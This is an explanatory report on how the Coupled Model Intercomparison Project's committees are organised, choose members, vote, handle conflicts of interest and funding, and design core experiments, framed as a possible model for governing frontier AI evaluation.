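# How Climate Model Intercomparison Is Governed, and What Body Could Do the Same for Frontier AI Evaluation

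## Climate model intercomparison and the committees that run it

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international project in which research institutions with rival climate models run the same experiments on them and publish the results side by side. It began in 1995 and has reached its seventh phase, CMIP7. Its projections underpin the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) organises the project through a few small committees of volunteer scientists.

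The committees exist because nobody can compare models from different teams until someone sets a common test. Suppose one team's model projects three degrees of warming by 2100 and another's projects four. The models may treat clouds differently, or one team may have assumed higher emissions, and nobody can tell which from the two numbers alone. Once both teams use the same emissions and simulate the same years, researchers can start to learn about the models from the difference in their results.

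AI developers have a similar problem. Frontier AI evaluation means testing what the most capable AI models can do and how safely they behave. Each model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A model that fails a task in one harness may pass it in another. Two companies' scores on the same tasks are comparable only if someone has also set a common harness, number of attempts and computing budget.

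### Models, experiments and phases

A climate model is a program that simulates the physics, chemistry and biology of the atmosphere, land and oceans. In a coupled model, the atmosphere and the ocean respond to each other during the run. Modellers can also run an atmosphere by itself and supply the sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. A sister project, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, did this for January 1979 to March 1996, according to WCRP's *Report of the Fourth Session* (2001). The institutions that build and run these models are called modelling centres. Each centre builds its model differently and so gets somewhat different results, according to *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026).

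A model intercomparison project, or MIP, is a set of experiments that several models run to the same specification. A MIP can be simple. In CMIP's second round, in the late 1990s, every group raised the carbon dioxide in its model's atmosphere by 1% a year, compounded, which doubles the concentration in about 70 years. Because the rise was the same in every model, differences in warming had to come from the models themselves or from random variability within each run.

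Experiments about the real past need more elaborate inputs called forcing datasets, which are prescribed records of things that drive the climate from outside, such as greenhouse gas concentrations, volcanic eruptions or the sun's output. The CMIP7 datasets let centres simulate 1850 to the end of 2021, whereas the previous phase stopped at 2014. CMIP recommends that all centres use the same datasets but cannot compel them to, though a centre that used different ones would lose most of the benefit of taking part.

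A phase is a numbered round of the project with its own experimental design. To contribute to CMIP7, a centre must run a small compulsory suite, the DECK, which stays much the same from one phase to the next so that scientists can compare model generations. Separate research communities also run specialised MIPs, currently 40, at their own pace. CMIP7 also has an Assessment Fast Track, a small subset of experiments that centres are to finish early enough for the next IPCC reports. The data network was due to stop accepting new results from the previous phase, CMIP6, on 7 April 2025, partly to free scarce staff for CMIP7, according to a March 2025 report to WCRP's top committee (WCRP, 2025).

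Participation has grown a good deal, although the counts measure different things. By October 2000, 21 groups in eight countries had supplied results to the first round, virtually every group in the world with a working coupled model. *The JSC/CLIVAR Working Group on Coupled Models (WGCM) Report to CLIVAR SSG-18* (Bony and Meehl, 2011) lists at least 21 groups and more than 40 models in CMIP5. In spring 2023, the commonly quoted figures were about 52 institutions in 26 countries and more than 140 models, as in SpaceRef's *Shaping the future of climate modeling from the UK*. For CMIP7, Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 modelling centres and over five million gigabytes of data. The drop from 52 to 30 probably reflects what each author counted, since several institutions can share one model and one centre can enter several. The number of CMIP7 models will not be certain until the data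 are in.

### Who decides what

WCRP is sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission and the International Science Council. The sponsors state their priorities but leave scientific direction to the Joint Scientific Committee (JSC), the programme's highest committee. According to the report on the JSC's April session (WCRP, 2026), a recommendation from any WCRP group has no status with the programme or its sponsors until the JSC approves it. The JSC spent much of that session on appointments, budgets and relations with outside bodies, while the climate experiments are chosen at lower levels of the programme.

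Six core projects sit below the JSC, and one of them, Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO), houses CMIP. According to WCRP, ESMO's Scientific Steering Group dates from June 2023 and its project office from November 2023. The steering group creates and closes panels within ESMO and makes the final decision on who joins some of them.

The Working Group on Coupled Modelling (WGCM), next in the traditional order, reviews and encourages the development of coupled models. It also supervised CMIP for most of the project's history. An older WCRP mission statement for the group, still online, lists organising model intercomparisons first among its duties and describes it as overseeing CMIP6.

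Two committees do the detailed work. The CMIP Panel designs the experiments and works with the scientists who lead the specialised MIPs so that their plans fit with the compulsory suite. It has also traditionally picked the experts who prepare forcing datasets, as CMIP explains on the Panel's page. The infrastructure panel, WIP, settles file formats, the descriptions attached to each file, variable names, and how data centres publish and correct results. If each centre stored rainfall under its own name and units, a researcher comparing 30 models would first have to write 30 conversions. WIP also checks each MIP's specifications against the existing standards.

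WIP does not have its own means of distribution. Users get the data through the Earth System Grid Federation, an international consortium of data centres with its own funders. WCRP has no formal agreement with the federation, but in April 2026 the JSC asked its secretariat to pursue one.

The CMIP International Project Office provides permanent staff support to both committees. It opened in March 2022, hosted by the European Space Agency. The office organises meetings, drafts agendas with the co-chairs, runs the open calls for new members and publishes official documents. The two committees also keep a joint public log of proposals, which lists the meeting that discussed each one and whether it passed. CMIP says the log is meant to make its decisions more transparent.

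The design of CMIP7 went through this chain in March 2024. At ESMO's first general meeting, the CMIP Panel, which had the detailed knowledge, drew up the proposals. WGCM, a wider group of modellers, endorsed them at its annual meeting a few days later, as DKRZ, the German climate computing centre that hosts ESMO's project office, reported at the time.

None of these bodies pays for the simulations. In *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, a presentation to the JSC, CMIP Panel co-chair Dunne (2026) credited national funders with a "huge in kind contribution" that covers the modelling centres, the data infrastructure and the makers of forcing datasets. The committees can decide what counts as a CMIP experiment, but they cannot order a centre to run one.

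### From 1995 to ESMO

CMIP is slightly older than the group that came to supervise it. In 1995 and 1996 the modellers involved met as a numerical experimentation group of CLIVAR, WCRP's project on climate variability and the ocean. WCRP reconstituted that group as WGCM in 1997. By its session of October 2000, WGCM counted CMIP among its most important and long-standing initiatives and had a CMIP Panel to handle the detailed organisation. PCMDI, a centre at an American laboratory, then held the results in two databases, one for simulations of the present climate and one for runs with rising carbon dioxide, and 25 smaller research projects drew on them.

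The same few people led CMIP for a long time. Gerald Meehl of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research chaired the CMIP Panel from 1995 to 2006, and Ronald Stouffer of the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory chaired it from 2007 to 2013. Both stayed on the Panel until 2020. The Panel also shared members with WGCM, the working group that supervised it. In 2011 both WGCM co-chairs, Meehl and Sandrine Bony, sat on the Panel, and the Panel's membership list from March 2023 includes both WGCM co-chairs of that time. Going from the Panel to WGCM therefore worked more as a way to bring in the other modelling groups than as an appeal to an outside authority. For example, the agenda for the December 2021 WGCM session gave each modelling group ten minutes to present its models and make suggestions for CMIP7.

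By then WCRP was already reorganizing the levels above. In WCRP's *ESMO*, a set of slides for the JSC, ESMO's interim co-chairs laid out the separate working groups and advisory councils for models, data and observations, and asked where they overlapped and who coordinated them. ESMO, the new core project, was to bring them together. This left CMIP's place unsettled, and the December agenda in WCRP's *Working Group on Coupled Modeling 24th session* (2021) reserved twenty minutes to discuss the role of WGCM and CMIP in ESMO.

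### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

The change is well documented for the infrastructure panel. WCRP's *WIP Terms of Reference* (2024), in force from 2 October that year, made WGCM the panel's parent body. WGCM received the panel's annual report and had to approve new members, but its control was already limited. If WGCM's liaison member did not respond to a pending decision after a month and two reminders, the panel could treat the decision as approved, and only ESMO's steering group could close the panel.

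In March 2025 the panel still reported to the JSC as the "WGCM Infrastructure Panel". By 24 July, CMIP's *Open call for WIP Stakeholder Panel members* (2025) described it as a subcommittee of ESMO and gave ESMO's steering group final approval of its core members, a power WGCM had held nine months earlier. The move therefore took effect in practice between late March and late July. The published rules followed in October, when WCRP (2025) issued new terms of reference under the name "WCRP ESMO Infrastructure Panel", keeping the abbreviation WIP but with the W now standing for WCRP.

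The CMIP Panel is harder to place because WCRP's own documents conflict. WCRP's *CMIP Panel Terms of Reference* (September 2024), apparently the latest it has published, describes the Panel as a panel of WGCM. CMIP's governance page, in a copy from March 2026, still places all CMIP activities "under the guidance and at the direction of the WGCM", a few lines after describing CMIP as part of ESMO. The Panel's own page, in a copy from April 2026, also describes it as a WGCM subcommittee.

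ESMO's leaders described the structure differently that same April. Their slides for the JSC, WCRP's *Earth System Modelling & Observations*, list WGCM among ESMO's working groups and put CMIP and WIP in a separate list of projects and panels, on the same level. The JSC's report on the session describes CMIP as a "flagship activity with ESMO", with its own agenda item and speaker. ESMO had also listed CMIP and WGCM separately in its slides for the May 2025 JSC session.

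Neither set of documents settles the matter. The web pages are poor evidence for 2026 because the governance page still calls WIP the WGCM Infrastructure Panel, months after WCRP changed that, and the membership list on the Panel's page is three years old. But a list on a slide does not establish who reports to whom. WCRP does not seem to have published a decision that moves the Panel, and the public record has no date for any formal change. The safest reading is that the CMIP Panel now works alongside WGCM and deals directly with ESMO and the JSC, while the formal reporting line to WGCM written down in September 2024 may never have been repealed.

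Meanwhile, WGCM's focus has changed. In its slides, ESMO calls this a "relaunch" and reports that newly recruited members first met in person in Kyoto in March 2026. In a call for further members, with a deadline of 30 June, WCRP sought people with experience in developing models. It described the group's work as evaluation and tuning, which means adjusting uncertain settings inside a model until its behaviour matches observations. The description still includes promoting model intercomparisons but does not mention supervising CMIP.

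The group's main new instrument is the WGCM Forum, "Frontiers in Earth System Modelling", which ESMO's office launched at the CMIP community workshop in Kyoto. More than 430 people attended the workshop in person. DKRZ (2026) reports that around 40 people took part in the Forum's opening session, and expects the Forum to meet every year alongside a large conference. ESMO wants any modelling centre to be able to discuss there how it builds its models. The Forum's first ideas were a paper on tuning, guidance on the use of AI and a shared platform for scientific computing. A workshop on calibration and tuning is planned for 2027.

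Under the 2024 arrangement, the Panel took its experiment design for approval to a working group, WGCM, where other modellers could accept it or object. The Forum gives more centres a chance to speak, but WCRP describes it as a platform for exchange and doesn't mention any role for it in endorsing experiments. If WGCM no longer endorses them either, modelling centres can give or withhold consent only through consultation or by declining to run an experiment.

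Some of the CMIP Panel's tasks are also moving to other bodies. One of its task teams developed the Rapid Evaluation Framework, software that checks new model output against observations soon after it arrives. In July 2026 ESMO's steering group advertised for a separate panel to govern the framework, with two co-chairs and up to 13 members. CMIP's *Open call for Climate-Rapid Evaluation Framework Panel members* (2026) offers non-voting seats to CMIP, WIP and three other activities. WGCM is not among the five, though other WCRP groups may ask for a seat.

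Forcing datasets may also come under a formal panel. CMIP's leaders told the JSC in 2025 that the scientists who produce them had so far worked as an informal consortium without a mandate, and in April 2026 ESMO and CMIP were still discussing who should govern the work. Dunne listed a new Forcings Panel among the priorities for the coming year. The reason is a plan to move CMIP from occasional large phases towards a "sustained mode", with forcing datasets extended by a year every year and new climate projections every five years. He also asked the JSC whether WCRP's structure and governance would have to change again to support this mode.

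## Setting up the committee: members, votes, conflicts of interest and money

The committees that run CMIP are small, so much depends on who sits on them and how they decide. WCRP sets out each committee's purpose, membership and decision rules in a document called its terms of reference. The most detailed public example is the one WCRP adopted in October 2024 for the infrastructure panel, WIP.

That text applied only to WIP, and WCRP issued a new version a year later, but much of it came from a template. According to a drafting note in the document, a committee did not have to change the standard clauses unless it had a specific cause, and any change required a vote and ESMO's approval. The CMIP Panel's terms, published by WCRP on 13 September 2024, follow the same membership guidelines. So do WCRP's *Working Group on Coupled Modelling (WGCM) Terms of Reference* (2025) and *ESMO Scientific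 Steering Group (ESMO SSG) Terms of Reference* (2025). Those committees probably have similar rules, but each could depart from the template, so a WIP clause does not show what the others do.

### Joining and leaving

The CMIP project office had to advertise a vacant WIP seat for at least a month. Applicants sent a statement of up to 500 words and a one-page CV. For an ordinary seat, the two co-chairs ranked two or three candidates and sent the list to WGCM's liaison member, who could approve it or propose a different order. This continued until both sides agreed. For a co-chair's seat, the whole panel ranked the candidates and WGCM's co-chairs approved the ranking. Applicants could not take part in their own selection, and nobody could contact the candidates until WGCM had approved the ranking.

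An open call like this widens the pool of candidates, but the sitting members still choose their successors. As a check on them, WGCM could refuse their choices. If the two sides could not agree, the people drawing up the shortlist could ask for arbitration, first from WGCM, which was a party to the disagreement, and then from ESMO's steering group.

The CMIP Panel recruited in much the same way. Under its call for new members (CMIP, 2024), the core members would draw up a shortlist and WGCM would give final approval. Applicants needed experience in at least one of four areas: CMIP itself, model development or experimental design, work with people who study climate impacts and adaptation, or scientific assessments such as the IPCC's. Someone who had never built a model could qualify. CMIP restricted the call to candidates based outside Australia, Japan, Europe and North America.

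The restriction addressed a real imbalance. *CMIP Annual Report 2022-2023* (Dingley, O'Rourke and Turner, 2023) lists 27 people on the full Panel, all working in high-income countries, including nine in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. By March 2025, according to CMIP's membership list, the core Panel had gained a member from Benin and another from Mexico, which CMIP evidently did not count as North America, so two of its eight members were from outside high-income countries. WCRP's general guidelines on membership set an expectation that at least a third of a committee will live outside high-income countries. The guidelines bind only WCRP's high-level steering committees, such as ESMO's, and WCRP only encourages the panels below them to follow.

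Without such a restriction, an open call may change little. CMIP received nearly 150 applications for the task teams that prepared CMIP7. Dingley and colleagues report that three-quarters of the applicants worked in Europe or North America, as did three-quarters of those CMIP accepted.

WIP's 2024 terms provided for two co-chairs and up to six other voting members, each responsible for a technical field such as file standards or data citation. The CMIP Panel, WGCM, the Earth System Grid Federation and CMIP's early-career group each had one non-voting seat. Up to three members who had completed their terms could stay on as emeritus members, to advise but not vote. WIP could therefore have at most 15 members. Voting members had to have an employer, and nobody could hold more than one vote within ESMO, except on temporary task teams.

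The co-chairs could remove a member who missed two meetings in a row without an excuse, broke WCRP's code of conduct or failed to declare a conflict of interest. They had to send their reasons to WGCM and ESMO's project office. The terms contain no right of appeal.

### Votes and approval by silence

WIP was to decide by consensus. If it could not, it voted, with a quorum of 75% of the voting members and a two-thirds majority needed to pass a decision. The rule could mean two-thirds of the members present or two-thirds of all voting members. With all eight voting seats filled, six members made a quorum, so a decision could pass with four votes (half the voting members) under the first reading but always needed six under the second.

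| Voting members present | Votes needed, if two-thirds of those present | Votes needed, if two-thirds of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |

If the share of votes needed to pass a proposal is counted among the members present, and all of them vote, three votes against block it and two do not, whatever the attendance. If the share is counted among all eight members, one vote against is enough to block a proposal at a six-person meeting. Three members could also prevent a vote by staying away, because the remaining five would be short of a quorum. The terms don't specify whether a member who steps aside because of a conflict of interest still counts towards the quorum. If not, three conflicts on the same question would prevent a vote on it even with all eight members present.

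The CMIP Panel also decides by consensus, under terms that WGCM approved in March 2023, and it records its decisions in the public log. This doesn't imply that the Panel has a fallback vote like WIP's. Consensus suits both committees because they can't force anyone to carry out a decision. Outvoting a member gains little if that member's modelling centre then declines to run the experiment.

When a decision needed WGCM's approval, WIP could treat a month's silence and two unanswered reminders as consent, provided the last reminder gave the deadline and warned that silence would count as approval. The rule kept slow replies from unpaid volunteers from delaying technical work that every modelling centre was waiting for, but it also meant that a decision could pass without anyone outside the panel having looked at it. WCRP did not extend the rule to stand-alone task teams. WIP needed approval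 from ESMO's steering group to set one up, and although a decision was expected within 30 working days, the terms had no provision for what would happen if the group did not reply.

### Term limits and the handover of 2022 and 2023

A voting member of WIP served a four-year term, which could be extended twice by two years each time, for a maximum of eight years. A member who became co-chair started a new term, but total service could not exceed ten years unless ESMO's steering group made an exception in rare circumstances.

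The early CMIP Panel had far less turnover. Two of its founding members, Gerald Meehl and Ronald Stouffer, stayed for 25 years; a ten-year limit would have required them to leave by 2005. Two others, Curt Covey and Mojib Latif, stayed until 2012. These long-serving members remembered why earlier phases were designed as they were, but the same few scientists also shaped the experiments for a generation.

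WIP's ten-year limit immediately affected three of the 12 people on its 2023 membership list. They had served since 2014, so they reached the limit in 2024, while CMIP7 was in preparation. When WGCM confirmed the terms, it extended expired memberships to the end of 2025 so that the departing experts could train their replacements. ESMO rejected a further proposal to add a membership clause allowing "a stable transition" during the Assessment Fast Track.

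The emeritus seats soften the limit, because WIP reviewed them every year but could renew them indefinitely. The CMIP Panel also has an emeritus member, Karl Taylor of the American centre PCMDI, who has been on the Panel since 2008. An emeritus seat keeps a long-serving expert's knowledge available while taking away their vote, though someone with 17 years' experience may still sway decisions.

The CMIP Panel changed its leaders before most of these rules existed. Its chair, Jean-François Lamarque of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, left in September 2022. WGCM's co-chairs proposed Helene Hewitt of the UK Met Office, WGCM's members accepted her in November, and she started in January 2023. In March, WGCM approved a new structure with a second co-chair, partly so that the Panel would depend less on one person. John Dunne of the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) took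 that post the same month. Dingley and colleagues mention no open call for either position in their account of the change.

So the leaders under whom CMIP later held open calls had been nominated. CMIP also had no permanent chair for about three months. WIP's 2024 terms of reference address that risk by staggering its two co-chairs' terms by at least a calendar year where possible. Hewitt and Dunne started two months apart. If their terms last four years, as WIP's do, both will end in early 2027, while modelling centres are still working on CMIP7.

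### In what sense the committee is neutral

Many of the people who set the tests work for institutions whose models are being compared. On the CMIP list of March 2025, they include at least three of the Panel's eight core members: both co-chairs and Olivier Boucher of IPSL, a French modelling centre. One of WIP's co-chairs also works for the Met Office.

These employers have a stake in the Panel's decisions. Each compulsory experiment takes up a centre's computing and staff time. A deadline may favour a centre whose new model is ready over one whose model is six months behind. The Panel does not grade the models, which limits how much a member could help an employer, but the choice of experiments still affects which models look good and which centres have the resources to take part.

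WCRP (2025) defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. The definition comes from the IPCC and also appears in WIP's 2024 terms. Read literally, the definition covers a Met Office scientist who votes on how much work the Met Office must do.

WIP's terms handle conflicts of interest through disclosure. Before any decision-making meeting, members had to review their interests and report possible conflicts to the co-chairs and project office staff. At the meeting, the co-chairs asked whether everyone had done so. A member with a conflict could take part only with the co-chairs' consent. There is a good case for leaving this to judgement, because excluding everyone with an interest would have removed most of the people who know what an experiment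 takes to run. But the terms do not require anyone to publish the disclosures. They also have no rule for a co-chair's own conflict, though presumably the other co-chair would decide.

The committees are neutral to the extent that their members come from competing centres and several countries, so a proposal that favoured one centre would have to get past the others. WIP also appointed people for their personal expertise and expected them to represent fields or regions beyond their own employer. This protects each centre from its competitors, but it does less for outsiders when all the centres want the same thing, such as fewer experiments or later deadlines. WGCM was a weak check on such shared interests because it too consisted of modellers. In 2023, however, the full CMIP Panel included two members from an advisory board on climate impacts and adaptation, fields whose researchers use the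 results.

WCRP's former Modelling Advisory Council is a precedent for a chair from outside WCRP's committees, but not for one who is independent of the institutions that build the models. The council only advised the JSC on modelling across the programme, and WCRP's terms for it required two co-chairs. One had to lead one of three working groups, including WGCM. The other had to be "independent", which meant having no formal affiliation to WCRP modelling groups. The terms appear to use "modelling groups" to mean WCRP's own committees, not the modelling centres, so a scientist employed by a centre could probably have qualified. WIP's 2024 terms did not reserve even this kind of independent seat.

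### Who pays

Panel members are unpaid. CMIP's 2024 call described meetings of about two hours every one or two months, an annual meeting with WGCM, and extra work on papers, workshops and task teams, with help for travel offered case by case. In practice the members' employers, which are often public bodies, cover the cost and allow the time. In *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025), a paper on CMIP's future, Hewitt acknowledges support from a Met Office programme funded by the British government.

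The European Space Agency hosts CMIP's project office in Oxfordshire, but the office's staff work for a contractor, HE Space Operations. In mid-2023 there were six of them, two part-time. WCRP therefore employs none of the people who organise CMIP from day to day, and the office depends on an agency whose main business is space.

CMIP's leaders also raise money for particular projects. In April 2026 Dunne told the JSC that fundraising had succeeded for the Rapid Evaluation Framework and that year's community workshop. He also listed a tender from the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service to support extensions of the historical forcing datasets, and two large EU research projects with substantial CMIP contributions. Most of this money is tied to a specific purpose, such as a dataset or a piece of software, so the committees cannot allocate it as they see fit.

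WCRP is short of money. Its secretariat told the same JSC session that the programme had lost its US grant and that the World Meteorological Organization and others were contributing less. WCRP was using its reserve to fill the gap in 2026 but did not expect to be able to draw on it as heavily in 2027. The reserve then turned out to be about 260,000 larger than the conservative estimate, and the JSC raised the allocations for core activities. CMIP is partly shielded because its simulations never depended on WCRP's budget. Cuts by national governments would be far more serious because they would affect the centres, the data archives and the members' salaries.

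The shortage has led WCRP to seek private donors. It has held initial discussions with the Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation, and is preparing a pitch to the finance sector that focuses on CMIP and on CORDEX, a sister project for regional climate modelling. Every approach to a company or foundation must go through the World Meteorological Organization's due-diligence procedure. Before any engagement begins, the group concerned must check with WCRP's secretariat, send the JSC a one-page summary and wait for clearance, which depends on the risk to WCRP's reputation. The procedure applies even if the money passes through another institution.

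Many at the session found the procedure too onerous, and the secretariat agreed to look for a simpler version, at least for small sums. Others asked how WCRP would guard against undue influence. The JSC's chair, Tim Naish, replied that protocols and due diligence would help. They may help only in part, because a donor who passes screening for reputation can still favour a particular experiment, and a clearance procedure does not govern what happens after the money arrives.

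### What the committees cannot compel

Under its mildly worded 2024 terms, WIP was to "encourage" proposals for new standards, "offer feedback" to funded projects and "advocate" for sustained funding. It had more power over specifications, which it could review and endorse. MIPs had a strong reason to follow WIP's naming rules, because users could not easily compare data that ignored the rules with everyone else's. But WIP could not make a national laboratory keep a data server running or assign a programmer to fix it.

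The CMIP Panel cannot compel a centre either, and it did not make the final decision on its own proposals. In its 2024 call, CMIP described WGCM as the decision-making body.

CMIP also depends on groups that WCRP does not run. Climate models cannot run projections without figures for future emissions. The teams that produce those figures from assumptions about population, energy and policy belong to a separate field with its own governing body, the Integrated Assessment Modelling Consortium. Dunne asked the JSC for a more structured relationship with the consortium, and the JSC agreed to pursue a memorandum of understanding. CMIP also depends on academic journals. Some scientists worry that peer review is too slow for papers on CMIP7 data to meet the IPCC's submission deadlines, but the JSC could only agree to work with CMIP's leaders on a public statement.

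### Pielke's criticism of the procedure

In 2026 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that CMIP lacks the basic rules of good governance. He did not allege wrongdoing. He wrote that CMIP's projections shape the IPCC's reports, national climate assessments and the stress tests that central banks require of commercial banks, and concluded that CMIP should meet the standards of an official advisory body. He listed seven things that people expect of such a body, including published terms of reference, a transparent way to select members, public comment on proposals and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and wrote that he could find no public CMIP documents describing procedures for them.

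Most of Pielke's evidence concerns ScenarioMIP, the specialised MIP that chooses which future emissions pathways climate models run. ScenarioMIP has its own Scientific Steering Committee, separate from the CMIP Panel and the WIP. Pielke largely treats the three bodies as one institution, but his charge fits some of them much better than others.

He is wrong about the terms of reference for two of the three groups. He concedes in a footnote that WIP's terms are public, but adds that the CMIP Panel's do not appear to be publicly indexed. WCRP had published the Panel's terms in September 2024, and the Panel's web page links to them. CMIP's early-career group also has public terms, which CMIP (2026) posted in April. He seems to be right about ScenarioMIP's committee. CMIP's page on the project names the committee's 21 members and links to workshop reports and proposals, but no terms of reference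 seem to be public.

That omission may not break any WCRP rule. WCRP asks for detailed procedures for nominating members, appointing them and voting in its guidelines on terms of reference for core activities. It defines these activities as its core projects, its temporary "lighthouse activities" and its training academy. A single MIP appears to fall outside that definition, even if its results are influential.

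The CMIP Panel and WIP hold open calls with written criteria, so Pielke's complaint that nobody can tell how CMIP selects its experts is too strong. ScenarioMIP held an open call in 2023, when its committee had 14 members. CMIP's *ScenarioMIP call for members of Scientific Steering Committee and Advisory Group* sought scientists from the Global South and people with expertise the committee lacked. It also set out the committee's duties, which include deciding on elements of the experimental design. However, the sitting committee chose the new members, and the call does not mention approval by anyone outside the committee. WIP's co-chairs at least had to persuade WGCM.

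The public also had a chance to comment, so Pielke's claim that there was no opportunity for public input is incorrect. ScenarioMIP ran a survey before its 2023 workshop, invited feedback on the workshop report and opened its draft proposal to consultation before submitting it to a journal. WGCM and the JSC both endorsed the scenarios. In WCRP's *Joint Endorsement Statement on the Process and Proposed Scenarios for CMIP7*, the JSC listed the principles behind them, such as covering a wide range of plausible futures. ScenarioMIP's process still falls short of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the American law Pielke holds up as a model, which requires committees to announce their meetings in advance and generally open them to the public.

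His figures on concentration are more informative. Of the 29 people credited with the dataset for the new scenarios, 16 work at one of two institutes, IIASA in Austria or PIK in Germany. A third of the 64 people behind the dataset and the accompanying paper had co-written at least one founding paper for the earlier generations of scenarios. The steering committee is more varied. Only three of its 21 members give IIASA or PIK as their affiliation, and seven work in countries outside the high-income group, exactly the one-third that WCRP expects of its high-level committees. But two of its three co-chairs work at the same American institute. The concentration is greatest among the teams that produce the scenario data, and an open call for committee members does not change who is on those teams.

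Pielke's case is strongest on conflicts of interest. He reports that a climate philanthropy, the ClimateWorks Foundation, funded scenarios for a network of central banks, and that leading modellers on that project also helped write the CMIP7 scenarios. He does not show that the grant affected the CMIP7 scenarios. But WCRP's definition of a potential conflict includes any circumstance that "could lead a reasonable person to question an individual's objectivity", and funding from a campaigning donor for closely related work arguably qualifies. ScenarioMIP does not seem to have published a rule requiring its members to disclose such funding.

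WIP has a conflict-of-interest rule, but it is much weaker than the ones Pielke cites. Experts at the European Food Safety Authority declare their own and their immediate families' interests over the previous five years. The authority's lawyers check the declarations before each meeting and exclude anyone with active commercial ties to the industry concerned. WIP's members examined only their current interests and reported them to their own co-chairs. At its April 2026 session, the JSC decided that WCRP's revised membership guidelines would require members of steering groups like ESMO's to declare conflicts. As they stand, the guidelines would not apply to a committee as low in WCRP's hierarchy as ScenarioMIP's.

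Pielke also quotes CMIP's leaders, who told the JSC in March 2025 that the project needed "more consistent and granular governance", and he takes this as an admission of the gap he describes. He is partly right, but the "informal consortium" in the same quotation refers to the scientists who make the forcing datasets, not to ScenarioMIP's committee.

How much this matters depends on whether CMIP is an advisory body. The American law covers committees that advise federal agencies, whereas CMIP coordinates research and has no government as its client. Scientists do not normally hold public hearings before they design an experiment. But in its endorsement statement for the scenarios, WCRP's JSC cited their "policy relevance" and expected them to inform the next IPCC report. Full advisory-committee rules would be a heavy burden for volunteers without a budget, but publishing terms and a list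 of interests for ScenarioMIP's 21 committee members would take little work.

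## Choosing the core experiments

The CMIP Panel cannot order anyone to run an experiment, so a compulsory list works only if nearly every modelling centre is able and willing to complete it. For CMIP6, the Panel asked centres to run five experiments with each model. Four of these are together called the DECK, and the fifth is a simulation of the recent past. DECK stands for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (German for "climate").

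*Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016), written by the Panel's members at the time, gives four criteria for a core experiment. The experiment should provide continuity between past and future phases, change as little as possible, and depend little on the inputs and scientific aims of any one phase. It should also be well established, so that centres run it anyway when they develop a model.

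Centres have less extra work when the core experiments are runs they would do anyway. A team with a new model has to simulate centuries under constant conditions to check whether the model's climate is stable, so contributing that run to CMIP mainly means formatting and publishing the files.

Most of the DECK experiments also isolate one aspect of a model's behaviour by holding almost everything else constant, a useful property that the four tests don't include.

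### The five required simulations

| Simulation | What the modellers do | Minimum length in simulated years |
|---|---|---|
| AMIP | Supply observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 2014 | 36 |
| Pre-industrial control | Hold conditions constant at about their 1850 state | 500 |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Multiply the 1850 carbon dioxide concentration by four at once and hold it there | 150 |
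| 1% increase | Raise carbon dioxide by 1% a year, compounded | 150 |
| *DECK subtotal* | | *836* |
| Historical | Supply the changing conditions of 1850 to 2014 | 165 |
| **Total** | | **1,001** |

The AMIP run takes its name from the sister project for atmosphere models. Modellers supply the ocean surface from observations, so errors in the simulated weather must come mainly from the atmosphere, the land or how they interact. If a coupled model produces too little rain over the Amazon and the same error appears in the AMIP run, a faulty ocean is probably not the main cause.

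The control run has no changes in the sun, no individual volcanic eruptions and no rising emissions, so the climate varies only through the model's internal processes. Researchers use the run to measure that variation. It is also the baseline for the other coupled experiments, which branch off from it. The deep ocean takes hundreds to thousands of years to adjust to 1850 conditions, which is longer than centres can wait. They run the model until at least the surface climate has steadied, a stage known as spin-up, and then start the official control run with some slow drift remaining.

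Analysts usually remove the drift by subtracting the control run from the experiment. If an experiment warms by 5 °C while the control warms by 0.1 °C over the same years, they attribute 4.9 °C to the experiment. They need control data for every year of the experiment, so the control must continue at least as long as every experiment that branches from it. A historical simulation that branches off at the start of the control and continues as a projection to 2300 needs a control of about 450 years.

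Modellers have to make some decisions even when a control run holds conditions constant. If they left out volcanic particles, the historical simulation would begin with an abrupt, artificial change. Its eruptions would reduce the heat entering the ocean, and part of the resulting change in sea level would come from the set-up. The Panel therefore specified a constant layer of particles with the same average effect as the eruptions of 1850 to 2014. Eyring and colleagues thank the climate scientist Jonathan Gregory for pointing out the problem.

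The two carbon dioxide experiments are deliberately unrealistic. Researchers use the quadrupling run to estimate how much a model would eventually warm. In the 1% run, the warming around the time the concentration doubles is called the transient climate response, which is smaller than the eventual warming because the ocean is still absorbing heat. Pollution particles and land use stay at their control settings, so any warming beyond drift and chance must come from the rise in carbon dioxide.

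The historical simulation is useful because researchers can check it against more than a century of measurements, although it does not isolate any single effect. A model can still match the observed warming for the wrong reason. If it is too sensitive to greenhouse gases but also exaggerates the cooling from pollution particles, the two errors may cancel.

The Panel made the historical simulation compulsory but kept it out of the DECK, because scientists keep revising their reconstructions of past conditions such as land use. Each phase's version therefore carries the phase's name, as in "CMIP6 historical". Eyring and colleagues concede that they could have excluded AMIP for similar reasons. They kept it because it is simpler and more routine, and because the observed ocean temperatures largely determine its results.

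A thousand simulated years is a substantial but manageable amount of work. If a model simulated ten years a day, running everything in sequence would take about 100 days, but centres can overlap the runs. E3SM's *v1 DECK simulations (low-res, water cycle)*, a planning page for the US Department of Energy's climate model, outlines a schedule in which both carbon dioxide runs and the first historical run would start from year 101 of the control run.

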